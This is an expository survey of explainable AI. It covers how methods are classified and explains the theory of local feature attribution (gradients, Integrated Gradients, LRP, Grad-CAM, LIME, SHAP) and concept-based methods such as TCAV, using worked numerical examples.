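# Surveys and taxonomies of explainable AI: local feature attribution and global concept explanations

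## What explanation methods explain and how they are sorted

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that develops methods for showing people how a machine learning model arrives at its outputs. These methods are needed because models such as neural networks are trained rather than written by hand. Training adjusts a network's parameters, often many millions of them, until its outputs fit a set of examples, and people can't make sense of the resulting parameters by reading them. An explanation method takes such a model and produces something a person can understand, such as a heatmap over a photograph or a ranked list of the facts that affected a loan decision.

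AI systems could explain their decisions before the term "explainable AI" (XAI) existed. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s used rules written by specialists, so a program such as MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules behind a particular diagnosis. Neural networks have no such rules to list. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues. It became popular only later, with a research programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force from May 2018, then gave companies a legal reason to be interested in explanations. The number of surveys has grown quickly since around then. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable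 Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, counted six papers from 2021 alone that offered a taxonomy of methods, and Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 50 surveys.

### From pixels to a class score

Most of the field's vocabulary can be illustrated with an image classifier that labels a photograph "zebra". The model receives the photograph as numbers, called input features. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 of them. In a model that scores loan applications, the input features would be table columns such as income, and in a text classifier they would be words.

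The network passes the numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines the previous layer's output using parameters learned in training to produce a new set of numbers. The numbers that a layer computes for a given photograph are its activations. Even the small demonstration network on the Stanford CS231n course page, which distinguishes only ten kinds of object, has 17 layers and 7,000 parameters. At the end, the network produces one number per class, called the class score or "logit", and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. The network labels the photograph "zebra" because the zebra score is the highest.

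Many explanation methods also need gradients. The gradient of the zebra score tells how much that score would rise or fall if one of the numbers feeding into it changed very slightly while the others stayed put. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, from 2013, turned this into a picture. The reasoning in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) starts from an easy case. If the zebra score were simply a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would give its importance. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but very close to any one photograph a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives

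∂(zebra score) / ∂(pixel),

computed at that photograph. Display the size of the derivative at every pixel, and the bright spots mark the places where the smallest change would move the score the most.

The result is a saliency map, a kind of feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. The derivatives hold only near the photograph used to compute them, so a second picture of a zebra has its own map. Many concept-based methods take the derivative with respect to the activations of a middle layer instead of the pixels.

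### Three distinctions that surveys share

Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found that they shared three distinctions but little else, and that they sometimes put the same method in different categories. In *GFGE*, a framework paper from October 2026, Zhong still describes these three distinctions as the usual way to organise the field.

A **post hoc** method explains an already trained model without changing it. The alternative is a model explainable by design, which surveys also call "ante hoc", "intrinsic" or "directly interpretable". Examples include a small decision tree and a concept bottleneck model, such as a network that first detects "striped" and "has hooves" and then computes the zebra score from those detections alone. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) give a practical reason for using post hoc methods: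 a team that already has an accurate model may find it hard to switch to another. However, these methods raise concerns about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, because a separate procedure can produce a convincing account that is wrong about the model.

Speith points out that even a decision tree, usually considered transparent, becomes a black box if it has enough branches. Many researchers also believe that transparent models are less accurate, although the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this for most, if not all, problems.

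A **model-agnostic** method needs only a model's inputs and outputs. One such method covers the zebra's flank with a grey patch, runs the photograph through the network again, and measures how far the score falls. This works even on a commercial model whose vendor keeps the internals secret. A **model-specific** method uses gradients or activations, so it needs access to them and a model of the right type. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of model-agnostic methods for microscope slides of tissue. Some need thousands of runs per slide, and a blank patch distorts the attribution because it doesn't look like real tissue.

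The third distinction is scope, the range of inputs an explanation applies to. A **local** explanation accounts for one prediction, or for predictions on inputs close to one another. A **global** explanation describes how a model behaves across a whole class, dataset or input space.

That last definition is deliberately broad because authors use "global" differently. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which presents an explanation toolkit from IBM, defines a global explanation as one that describes the behaviour of the entire model. Kim and colleagues require only that the explanation hold for most inputs in a class. By their definition, a classifier with a thousand classes can have a global explanation of "zebra" that does not cover the other 999.

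*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) uses the term "cohort" for explanations between local and global, which cover a subgroup of the data or a region of the model's decision space. An explanation of the zebra class is arguably a cohort explanation in this sense. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) treats scope as a range from local to global and notes that global techniques can also be applied to a subgroup, so the difference between "cohort" and "global" is partly a matter of naming.

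Innani and colleagues treat the three distinctions as independent axes. Speith is a little more cautious, since the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific applies only to post hoc methods. Scope applies to both post hoc methods and inherently interpretable models. For example, a huge decision tree may be impossible to understand as a whole, yet anyone can follow the path of a single case through it. Innani and colleagues surveyed over 100 studies in pathology and found that most methods were post hoc, model-specific and local.

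### Scope and vocabulary

Explanations also differ in their units, which none of these distinctions covers. An explanation of why a model labels an image "zebra" can refer to pixels or to stripes. "Striped" is a concept, meaning a property of inputs above the level of raw features, and a concept explanation explains the model's behaviour in terms of such properties.

The choice matters because knowing which part of an input influenced a model often doesn't tell us why it did. In an example from *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024), a heatmap highlights the golf ball in a photograph without showing whether the network responded to the round shape or the dimples. Kim and colleagues describe this as a gap between the model's space, built from pixel values and activations, and the human space, built from concepts. They treat an interpretation as a mapping from the model's space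 to the human one, and expect any such mapping to be incomplete because it cannot cover every concept that people might have.

This question is easily confused with scope. Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, which tests how a class depends on a concept the user chooses, by contrasting it with saliency maps. Saliency maps give local explanations in terms of pixels, whereas TCAV gives global explanations in terms of concepts. Because the two methods differ in both respects, a reader could wrongly conclude that concept explanations must be global.

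Other work separates the scope of an explanation from the units it uses. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which appeared some months before TCAV and shares Been Kim as a co-author, lists "global vs. local" as a property of the task a person faces and the basic units of explanation as a property of the method. These units may be raw features or derived ones that mean something to an expert, such as "chair" for a collection of pixels. Sokol and Flach likewise have separate checklist entries for scope and "explanation domain", which can be the original data or a transformed version, such as patches of an image instead of single pixels.

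A formula in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) makes the separation exact for one type of model. The model computes its output as

f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + θ₂(x)·h₂(x) + … + θ_K(x)·h_K(x).

Here each h(x) is the value of one unit of explanation for the input x, and each θ(x) is the weight of that unit. The explanation is in terms of pixels if the h's are raw pixels, and in terms of concepts if they are detectors of strokes or stripes. Both kinds of explanation are local because the weights depend on x.

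Two scopes and two vocabularies give four kinds of explanation:

| | In input features | In concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **One prediction** | A saliency map of one zebra photograph | The contribution of "striped" to the zebra score of one photograph |
| **A class or dataset** | The importance of each feature, averaged over a dataset | The influence of "striped" on the zebra class |

Saliency maps are in the top left cell and TCAV is in the opposite corner, at the bottom right. The other two cells contain less well-known methods.

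Averaged feature importance suits tables better than photographs. In a loan model, the column "income" means the same thing for every applicant, so its average contribution over ten thousand applicants is informative. A pixel in a fixed position may show a zebra's ear in one photograph and grass in the next. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, avoid this problem by averaging saliency over named parts of the image, using 100 photographs for each of three classes. For Chihuahuas, the eyes ranked highest, which is a useful finding about a body part rather than about pixels. For images, at least, widening the scope of a saliency map tends to turn it into an explanation in terms of concepts, so the columns of the grid are less separate than they look.

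De Santis and colleagues use one method for both local and global concept explanations. They estimate how much "striped" contributes to the zebra score of a single photograph, then average that contribution over many zebra photographs to explain the class. Kim and colleagues tested widely used networks and found that "striped" matters for the zebra class. *FastCAV* (2025), which finds the concept directions with less computation, reported the same result.

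A concept's importance for a class can differ from its importance for one photograph. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses models in which the class score is a weighted sum of concept values. The weight on "striped" measures its importance for zebras in general, but its importance for one photograph also depends on how strongly the model detects stripes there. Suppose the weight is 2. In a photograph with crisp stripes, detected at 0.9, the concept adds 1.8 points to the zebra score. In a photograph of a muddy zebra, with stripes detected at 0.1, it adds only 0.2. If the model still classifies the second photograph as a zebra, the decision depended mainly on something else in the picture. The class-level weight is the same for both photographs, so it doesn't show this difference.

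### Who wants which explanation

Arya and colleagues use a bank to illustrate the demand for local and global explanations. An applicant whose loan the model refused wants to know the main reasons and have some idea of what to change before applying again, which requires a local explanation based on the applicant's own profile. A bank executive wants assurance that the model generally relies on sensible factors, which requires a global explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose much the same division, with local explanations used to justify a specific decision and global ones used for scientific understanding or detecting bias.

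Developers looking for errors sometimes need both local and global explanations, although *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) assigns debugging to local explanations and auditing to global ones. Hinns and Martens cite a standard image collection in which about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a watermark, which models trained on the collection learned to use as a shortcut. A developer who checks a handful of heatmaps may never see a watermark. Reading thousands of heatmaps is impractical, and a summary of the whole class can hide behavior that occurs on only some of the images.

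The right vocabulary also depends on the reader. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, separate AI novices, data experts and AI experts, and match design goals to each group. Pathologists are another kind of expert, and they think in terms of glands and dividing cells. Innani and colleagues argue that pixel maps show pathologists "where" and "how much" but not "why".

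According to Arya and colleagues, regulators want to understand a system as a whole to check that it complies with the law. The law is less definite about what to provide. Zhong notes that the transparency rules of the GDPR and the EU AI Act vary with the application and do not require the same kind of explanation for every output. In medicine, according to Innani and colleagues, neither the US Food and Drug Administration nor the European CE marking scheme specifies how much explainability evidence is enough, so developers do not know what to submit and reviewers do not know what to ask for. Explainability may not be decisive anyway. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts on AI-based biomarkers that classed performance and generalisability as essential, but explainability only as recommended.

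## Theory: how local attribution methods assign credit to inputs

A local attribution method takes one output of a model and divides the credit for it among the input features. The right division can be unclear even with two inputs. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ outputs 6 at the point (2, 3). Setting either input to zero reduces the output to 0, so each input could be credited with all 6, but the credits would then add up to 12. Attribution methods use different rules to divide the credit in such cases and give different answers.

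### Gradients

The plain gradient, which the first saliency maps displayed, measures sensitivity instead of contribution. At (2, 3), the derivative is 3 with respect to x₁ and 2 with respect to x₂, so a tiny increase in x₁ raises the output more than an equal increase in x₂. The method requires access to the model's derivatives. The user chooses little beyond which output to explain and whether to keep the gradient's signs.

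Multiplying each derivative by its input's value gives "gradient times input", which is 3·2 = 6 for x₁ and 2·3 = 6 for x₂. These scores look more like contributions, but they add up to 12, twice the output.

Gradients also mislead when a score has levelled off. Suppose a zebra score equals the amount of striping, x, up to x = 1 and then stays flat. For a photograph with x = 2 the derivative is zero, although the stripes produced the entire score. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, describe Integrated Gradients as a remedy for this saturation. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

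IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dt.

With a baseline of zero striping, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the stripes a score of 1, which is the full output.

For x₁·x₂ with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), the line from the baseline to the input runs through the points (2t, 3t), with t going from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ along this line is 3t, which averages 1.5, so the score for x₁ is 2 · 1.5 = 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2t, which averages 1, so the score for x₂ is 3 · 1 = 3. The two scores add up to the output, 6.

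Integrated Gradients needs the same access to the model as the plain gradient but more computation, because it evaluates the gradient at many points along the line from the baseline to the input. The baseline is difficult to choose. A black image is common, but the factor (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) then gives every pure black pixel a score of zero, including those in a zebra's dark stripes.

### Relevance and class activation maps

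Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron splits its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied. In the basic rule, neuron i has activation aᵢ and the connection from i to j has weight wᵢⱼ. The relevance of neuron i is then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

If a neuron with relevance 6 received 4 units from one input and 8 from another, the inputs get 2 and 4. Leaving aside the constant terms in each layer, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to roughly the class score. The denominator in each share is the sum of the contributions, which can come close to zero when positive and negative contributions cancel, making the shares very large. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator, while LRP-αβ handles positive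 and negative contributions separately. The user has to choose a rule for each layer, and the method needs every weight and activation in the network. Oliva and Lago-Fernández note that for some architectures the rules reduce to gradient computations, so LRP differs less from gradient methods than its description suggests.

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, whose middle layers consist of many "channels". Each channel is a small grid of activations that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Write Aₖ(p) for the activation of channel k at position p. Grad-CAM first computes one weight per channel, αₖ, by averaging the derivative of the class score with respect to Aₖ(p) over all positions. The map is then

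M(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ·Aₖ(p)).

Grad-CAM uses the activations and gradients of a layer the user chooses, usually the last convolutional one. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that layer typically has a 7-by-7 grid, so each value covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels and the enlarged heatmap is blurry. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, which discards evidence against the class, and the heatmap's values don't add up to the class score.

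### LIME and SHAP

LIME needs only inputs and outputs. It creates variations of the input, for example by deleting words from a sentence or greying out patches of a photograph, and runs them all through the model. It then fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum, to the results by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

over the variations z, where the weight π(z) is larger for variations closer to the original. The coefficients of g are the attributions. For x₁·x₂, sampled evenly around (2, 3), they come out at about 3 and 2, the same as the gradient.

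In LIME, the user's main choice is the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone who earns less than 30,000 and accepts everyone else. For an applicant who earns 25,000, the model refuses every variation within 2,000 of that income, so LIME gives income a coefficient of zero. If the neighbourhood extends to 20,000, the model accepts some variations, and income gets a nonzero coefficient. Both results are correct for their neighbourhoods.

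SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among its players. The players here are the d input features. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The score of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S without j. In words, let the features enter one at a time, record how much the output changes when j enters, and average over every possible order. For x₁·x₂ with absent features set to zero, whichever input enters first adds nothing and whichever enters second adds 6. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 3.

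Twenty features have about a million subsets, so practical versions sample them. The user still has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent, since most models can't run with a column missing. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) distinguishes three common answers. Baseline SHAP substitutes a fixed reference value. Marginal SHAP averages over values drawn from the dataset regardless of the other features, which can produce impossible cases such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Conditional SHAP draws only values that fit the features still present. This avoids impossible cases but can give credit to a feature the model never uses. If a model depends on income alone, and a column for tax paid tracks income exactly, conditional SHAP gives tax half the credit, because knowing the tax is as good as knowing the income.

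The baseline matters even in the two-input example:

| Method, for x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | n/a |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley, baseline (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

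With baseline (1, 1), the attributions total 5 because the model already outputs 1 there and they account only for the difference. x₁ ranks first by gradient, x₂ ranks first with this baseline, and the two tie with baseline (0, 0).

### What the axioms settle

Defenders of Integrated Gradients and SHAP usually appeal to axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list four for Shapley values. Efficiency, also called attribution completeness, requires the scores and the baseline output to add up to the model's output. Symmetry gives interchangeable features equal scores. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to a feature that never changes the output. Additivity, a form of linearity, requires the attributions for a sum of two models to equal the sum of the two models' attributions.

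Completeness rules out gradient times input for the example above, because its attributions sum to 12 while the output is 6. But the axioms don't single out one method. Integrated Gradients satisfies versions of all four, and it agrees with the Shapley value on x₁·x₂ but not on x₁·x₂². The latter outputs 18 at (2, 3), with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives 6 to x₁ and 12 to x₂, because x₂ is squared. The Shapley value gives 9 to each. Enouen and Liu explain that it splits every interaction equally among the features involved, regardless of the interaction's form. Shapley's proof that only one rule satisfies the axioms applies to games in which each player is either present or absent, while Integrated Gradients also uses inputs between the baseline and the actual values.

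Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, worked out how much the axioms do fix. If a method satisfies completeness, linearity and a version of the dummy axiom that they call sensitivity, its attribution for any smooth model f is

∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + remainder,

where ∇f(x₀) is the gradient at any reference point x₀ the analyst likes and ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. The main term is gradient times input, measured from the baseline. The remainder is the method's attribution for whatever part of f a straight-line approximation misses, and under a further continuity condition its size is at most proportional to the curvature of the model. A linear model has no curvature, so all such methods agree on it exactly. In the x₁·x₂ example, with x₀ = (2, 3), the main term is (6, 6) and the remainder is (−3, −3). Half of the main term has to come off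 again, and this is a very mild curve by the standards of a deep network.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and sensitivity are too restrictive and keep only linearity. Their method first assigns scores to models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then builds other models as sums of these. One version scores a feature by the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary freely. For x₁·x₂ at (0.4, 0.6), with inputs between 0 and 1, the scores are 0.2 and 0.3. Each score is easy to interpret, although they don't add up to the output of 0.24.

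Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that axioms such as sensitivity are useful sanity checks but don't establish what the scores mean or what a correct explanation would be. A method can satisfy all of these axioms and still produce scores that users can't use to answer any question they have.

### What users cannot infer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a theorem about methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich. Roughly, the class must contain models that behave differently near the input and make up for the difference elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. The user tries to use the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for instance that the loan score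 rises with income near a given applicant or that it falls.

The problem arises even with a single feature, such as an applicant's income. Completeness forces the attribution to equal the output at the applicant's income minus the output at the baseline. Suppose one model's score rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 6 at the applicant's income, while another's rises from 0 to 8 and is falling when it passes through 6 at the same income. The attribution is +6 for both, so a user who reads "+6" as "earn more and the score will rise" is wrong about the second model. The theorem is that no rule for interpreting the attributions can beat a coin toss in the worst case. A rule's worst-case success rates on rising and falling models add up to at most 100 per cent, which a coin toss also achieves.

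The result also applies to searching for spurious features and advising people on how to change a decision. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define the question and then run the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, a user who wants to know whether more income would help the applicant can run the model with several slightly higher incomes. For anyone with access to the model, this seems better than inferring the answer from a SHAP value.

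Enouen and Liu looked for the conditions under which SHAP does support such inferences. They consider the conditional version of SHAP and treat its values as functions over all inputs rather than scores at a single input. SHAP then passes every test of this kind if and only if the possible models contain no interactions between features. As a practical check, they suggest training a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, on the same data. If it is about as accurate as the original model, SHAP is generally trustworthy for that dataset. Additive models often do well on tabular data, but Enouen and Liu found a large accuracy gap on a bird-classification task, which is a reason for particular caution with images.

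The plain gradient isn't complete, so Bilodeau's theorem doesn't apply to it. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a result that does. Günther and colleagues start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that give the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if keeping only the models that would also have produced it leaves a less complex set, where complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

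If a model could be any differentiable function, a user can learn almost nothing about its overall trend from its gradient at one point. For example, f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) always stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, but its derivative swings between −9 and 11. SHAP values are similarly uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative once the user knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP values do once the user knows that the tree is shallow.

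These statements concern what the user knows. A trained network may well be smoother than the worst function in its class, but an applicant cannot tell this from SHAP values. Günther and colleagues therefore propose that developers disclose such properties, or vouch that an explanation holds for a whole region around the input. They doubt that, without such information, current local methods are appropriate for the explanations that Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires.

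Correlated features cause problems for attribution even in simple models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. In this theorem, a complete ranking is one that puts every pair of features in order. If income and tax paid are nearly interchangeable, one training run may produce a model that relies on income and the next an equally accurate model that relies on tax. A complete ranking must then either change between runs or be wrong about one of the models. The remaining option is to give up completeness and declare the two features tied. The proof is four lines long and has been checked with the proof assistant Lean.

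*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also derives an impossibility result from a single group of correlated features, so it assigns scores to groups. For x₁·x₂, the pair would get a score of 6, which would not need to be split.

### Suppressor variables

Haufe, Wilming and their co-workers raise a different objection, which applies even to linear models with perfect accuracy. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with two measurements. The quantity to predict, z, is either 1 or −1. The first measurement is z plus noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting z. But the model x₁ − x₂ cancels the noise and recovers z exactly, so the best model has to use x₂. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

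Suppose z = 1 and η = 3, so that x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 4 to x₁ and −3 to x₂. LRP gives the same scores, and so does marginal SHAP if both measurements average zero. A reader would take x₂ as strong evidence against the class, although it provides no evidence about the class.

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general version with correlated Gaussian noise. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both marginal and conditional SHAP all gave the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise in the two features was correlated. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't help, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods performed poorly on this kind of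 artificial data.

Methods that take account of how the features vary together can avoid the error. One of them, called Pattern, multiplies the model's weights by the covariance matrix of the features. In the example above, with noise of variance s², the scores are

x₁: (1 + s²)·1 + s²·(−1) = 1, and x₂: s²·1 + s²·(−1) = 0.

This works for linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea with PatternLocal, which applies a similar conversion to a local linear approximation such as LIME's. PatternLocal produced fewer false positives than the competing methods on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark that includes non-linear tasks.

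It is debatable whether a non-zero score for a suppressor is an error. The model does compute with x₂, and its accuracy drops if x₂ goes missing, so a developer deciding which columns to delete needs to know this. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this use, but argue that most others require a high-scoring feature to be statistically associated with the target. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that older patients are more at risk. A hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing the effect of sex from some other feature, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. The scores are defensible as descriptions of the formula, but they don't support the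 conclusions that people usually draw from them.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 pictures of each. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In a second version, half of each had the watermark, and in a third, none did. The networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark carried no information.

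Five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two variants of LRP, each gave pixels in the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever data the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or merely common during training explained 2 to 3%. The watermarked area received even more importance in networks that had never seen a watermark in training, so the effect cannot be due only to networks learning to use a common but uninformative watermark as a suppressor.

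Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour coding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same and the networks were just as accurate, but LRP-ε and a gradient-based version of SHAP now assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's result suggests that this happens because attributions close to gradient times input tend to give large scores to pixels with large numbers, and the coding determines which pixels those are. So a heatmap that highlights a watermark is poor evidence that the model learned to rely on it.

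### Where the evidence is and what it is

Heatmaps are often criticised for showing which parts of an image influence a model's output but not which features in those parts matter, as in the golf ball example. Grad-CAM can lose this information because it adds the network's channels together at each position. One channel may respond to round outlines and another to dimpled texture, but the resulting heatmap shows only the position. Pixel-level methods never have this information, because a pixel is only a location with a colour value.

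The complaint is much weaker for tabular data. A score of −1.5 for "income" refers to a property that the applicant understands and whose value is in the same row. But the score doesn't show how the model used that value. With baseline (0, 0), the models x₁·x₂ and 1.5·x₁ + x₂ both output 6 at (2, 3), and each input gets a score of 3 in both models. Setting x₁ to zero removes the entire output in the first model but only half of it in the second. This difference matters to someone deciding which input to change.

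A word means something on its own, but its meaning also depends on its neighbours. If a sentiment classifier rates "not bad at all" as positive and the heatmap highlights "bad", the reader can't tell whether the network took account of the negation or merely associates "bad" with praise because of favourable slang in its training data. Oliva and Lago-Fernández's checks on their measure of explanation quality reflect a difference between text and images. They tested the measure on film reviews against a list of words that people had rated for sentiment, which concerns meaning, but on photographs against regions that people had marked, which concerns only location.

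The complaint that attribution methods show "where, not what" applies mainly to images, and concept explanations could answer it. Attribution methods also don't show how a model uses a feature. This limitation applies to images, tables and text alike, and Haufe and colleagues expect concept explanations to share it. For example, a network might detect "bright sunlight" only to correct for its effect on the contrast of a zebra's stripes. An explanation could then correctly name sunlight as something the network uses, even if zebras are no more common in sunny photographs than in dull ones.

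## Theory: how concept methods test ideas that people name

The concept methods in this section need a person to name a concept, such as "striped", and label examples of it. Other methods find concepts without labels. The first step in testing a named concept is to find what represents it in the network's activations, and the second is to measure whether that affects the network's score for "zebra". Several well-known methods carry out only the first step, but a network can represent stripes without using them to compute that score.

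### TCAV

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) carries out both steps. The analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, neither of which have to come from the network's training data. For one class, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one chosen layer. If that layer computes 1,000 numbers, each photograph becomes a point in 1,000-dimensional space. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side.

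The analyst then turns to photographs of zebras. Let h be the zebra score as a function of the layer's activations, a(x) the activations for photograph x, and v the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the zebra score to "striped" at x is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v.

S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move a tiny distance in the "striped" direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

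Suppose the layer has just two activations, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and there are five zebra photographs:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Calculation | Sensitivity to "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.3 − 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 5 | (−0.2, −0.1) | −0.12 − 0.08 | −0.2 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5, or 0.6.

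The TCAV score doesn't depend on the magnitude of the sensitivities. If the three positive sensitivities shrank to 0.01 each, the score would still be 0.6, but the average sensitivity would fall from 0.228 to −0.074. Moving towards "striped" would then lower the zebra score on average. A TCAV score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for 90% of the zebra score. Kim and colleagues note that an analyst could instead use a measure that includes magnitude.

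The TCAV score is also less global than its usual label suggests, because it is a count over the rows of the table, and each row is a local concept explanation. A score of 0.6 could mean that stripes help in side views and hurt in close-ups of the head, which an analyst can check by keeping the individual sensitivities. If the model's output for the class is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, as it often is for the last layer before the output, the gradient is the same for every photograph and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

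Even two random sets of pictures produce a boundary, and hence a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a fresh random set each time, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of a widely used network, the test eliminated "dotted" even though it got a high score for zebras. But the test would also discard a concept that strongly raises the network's output for the class in half of the class's pictures and strongly lowers it in the other half, because that concept would score about 0.5.

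The test can't show that the CAV represents the intended concept, because a CAV can consistently capture something else the examples share. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits CEOs wear. They also describe the relative CAV, which replaces the random photographs with examples of competing concepts. A CAV that separates striped textures from dotted and meshed ones is less likely to represent texture in general.

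### What stands for a concept inside the network

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes many concept methods in one notation. A "probe" computes an output from a layer's activations, and a second function converts that output into a value between 0 (concept absent) and 1 (concept present). The probe differs between methods. In TCAV it is a weighted sum of activations, so activations on one side of a flat boundary count as showing a concept such as "striped".

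Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, object that a network is trained only to separate classes, so there is no reason to expect a flat boundary between examples that have a concept and examples that lack it. Suppose a network that distinguishes zebras, tigers, lions and cows places them at the four corners of a square, with zebras and tigers diagonally opposite each other. The network can classify all four correctly because a straight line can cut off any one corner, but no straight line puts both striped animals on one side and both plain ones on the other. A CAV for "striped" would therefore fail, even though the network keeps striped and plain animals well apart.

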